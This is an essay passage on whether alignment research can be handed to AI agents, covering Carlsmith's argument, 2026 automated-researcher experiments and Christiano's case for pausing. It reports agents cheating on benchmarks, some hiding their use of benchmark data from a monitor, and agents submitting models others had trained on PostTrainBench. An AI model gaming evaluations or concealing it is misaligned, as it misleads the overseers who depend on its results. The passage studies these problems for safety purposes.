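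In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests handing empirical alignment research over to AI before conceptual research. People can judge research by examining the work or the process behind it. With a colleague's paper they do both, since they often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this about an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely. Carlsmith thinks they can do this for empirical research, which looks to him like normal science. Conceptual research is harder to judge because people can often evaluate a claim only by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which human research is good.

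He would therefore automate empirical research first and use it to develop and test better ways of judging the rest. This order seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Somebody still has to decide whether those tests show that a method works on conceptual research.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic's 2026 experiments support the optimists on research whose results can be scored. After their agents far outperformed people at weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They also found that no practical limit on how often agents could submit results prevented cheating, because the agents budgeted their attempts more carefully.

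*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the later work on ten kinds of misbehavior. The researchers chose these failures partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, since they would judge each fix by public benchmarks rather than human impressions. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and it couldn't change the paper afterwards. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark entirely secret from them.

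The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that people submitted ideas for. The comparison favored the agents because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of about 150. A more useful finding is that methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalize. The agents succeeded because people had given them several good benchmarks for each failure.

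A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents concealed that they had used benchmark data. That figure leaves out any cheating the monitor missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a similar problem with PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can train models. Its team had to re-audit the rankings after agents submitted models that someone else had already trained instead of the ones they were supposed to train.

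There is good evidence that AIs can already improve measurable kinds of alignment, but these experiments didn't test the judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Even Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A company can reasonably adopt an AI's fix for deception if the fix still works on tests the AI never saw, because the company can keep testing and retrain the model if the fix fails. It should demand much more evidence before accepting an AI's conclusion that the next model is safe. At the least, some of that evidence should come from people or systems that don't share the AI's training, and the company should be able to stop the new model if the conclusion is wrong.

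### The price of waiting

Refusing AI help with alignment research also has a downside. Carlsmith wants to automate this research mainly because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AIs speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on humans, safety will fall further behind. Refusing the help is therefore much safer if companies also slow down developing new models.

In November 2026, Christiano told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He also doubted that companies assessed risk well enough to notice when things started to go wrong. According to Patel's summary, Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise they might be unable to slow down later, even if they saw that they were losing control.

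According to the same summary, Christiano expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models and gives no single current approach better than even odds of working. Combining several approaches would help more if they would fail for different reasons. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. If all three would fail for the same reason, the chance would still be 40%. In either case, people would need to know which approach had worked before they relied on it.
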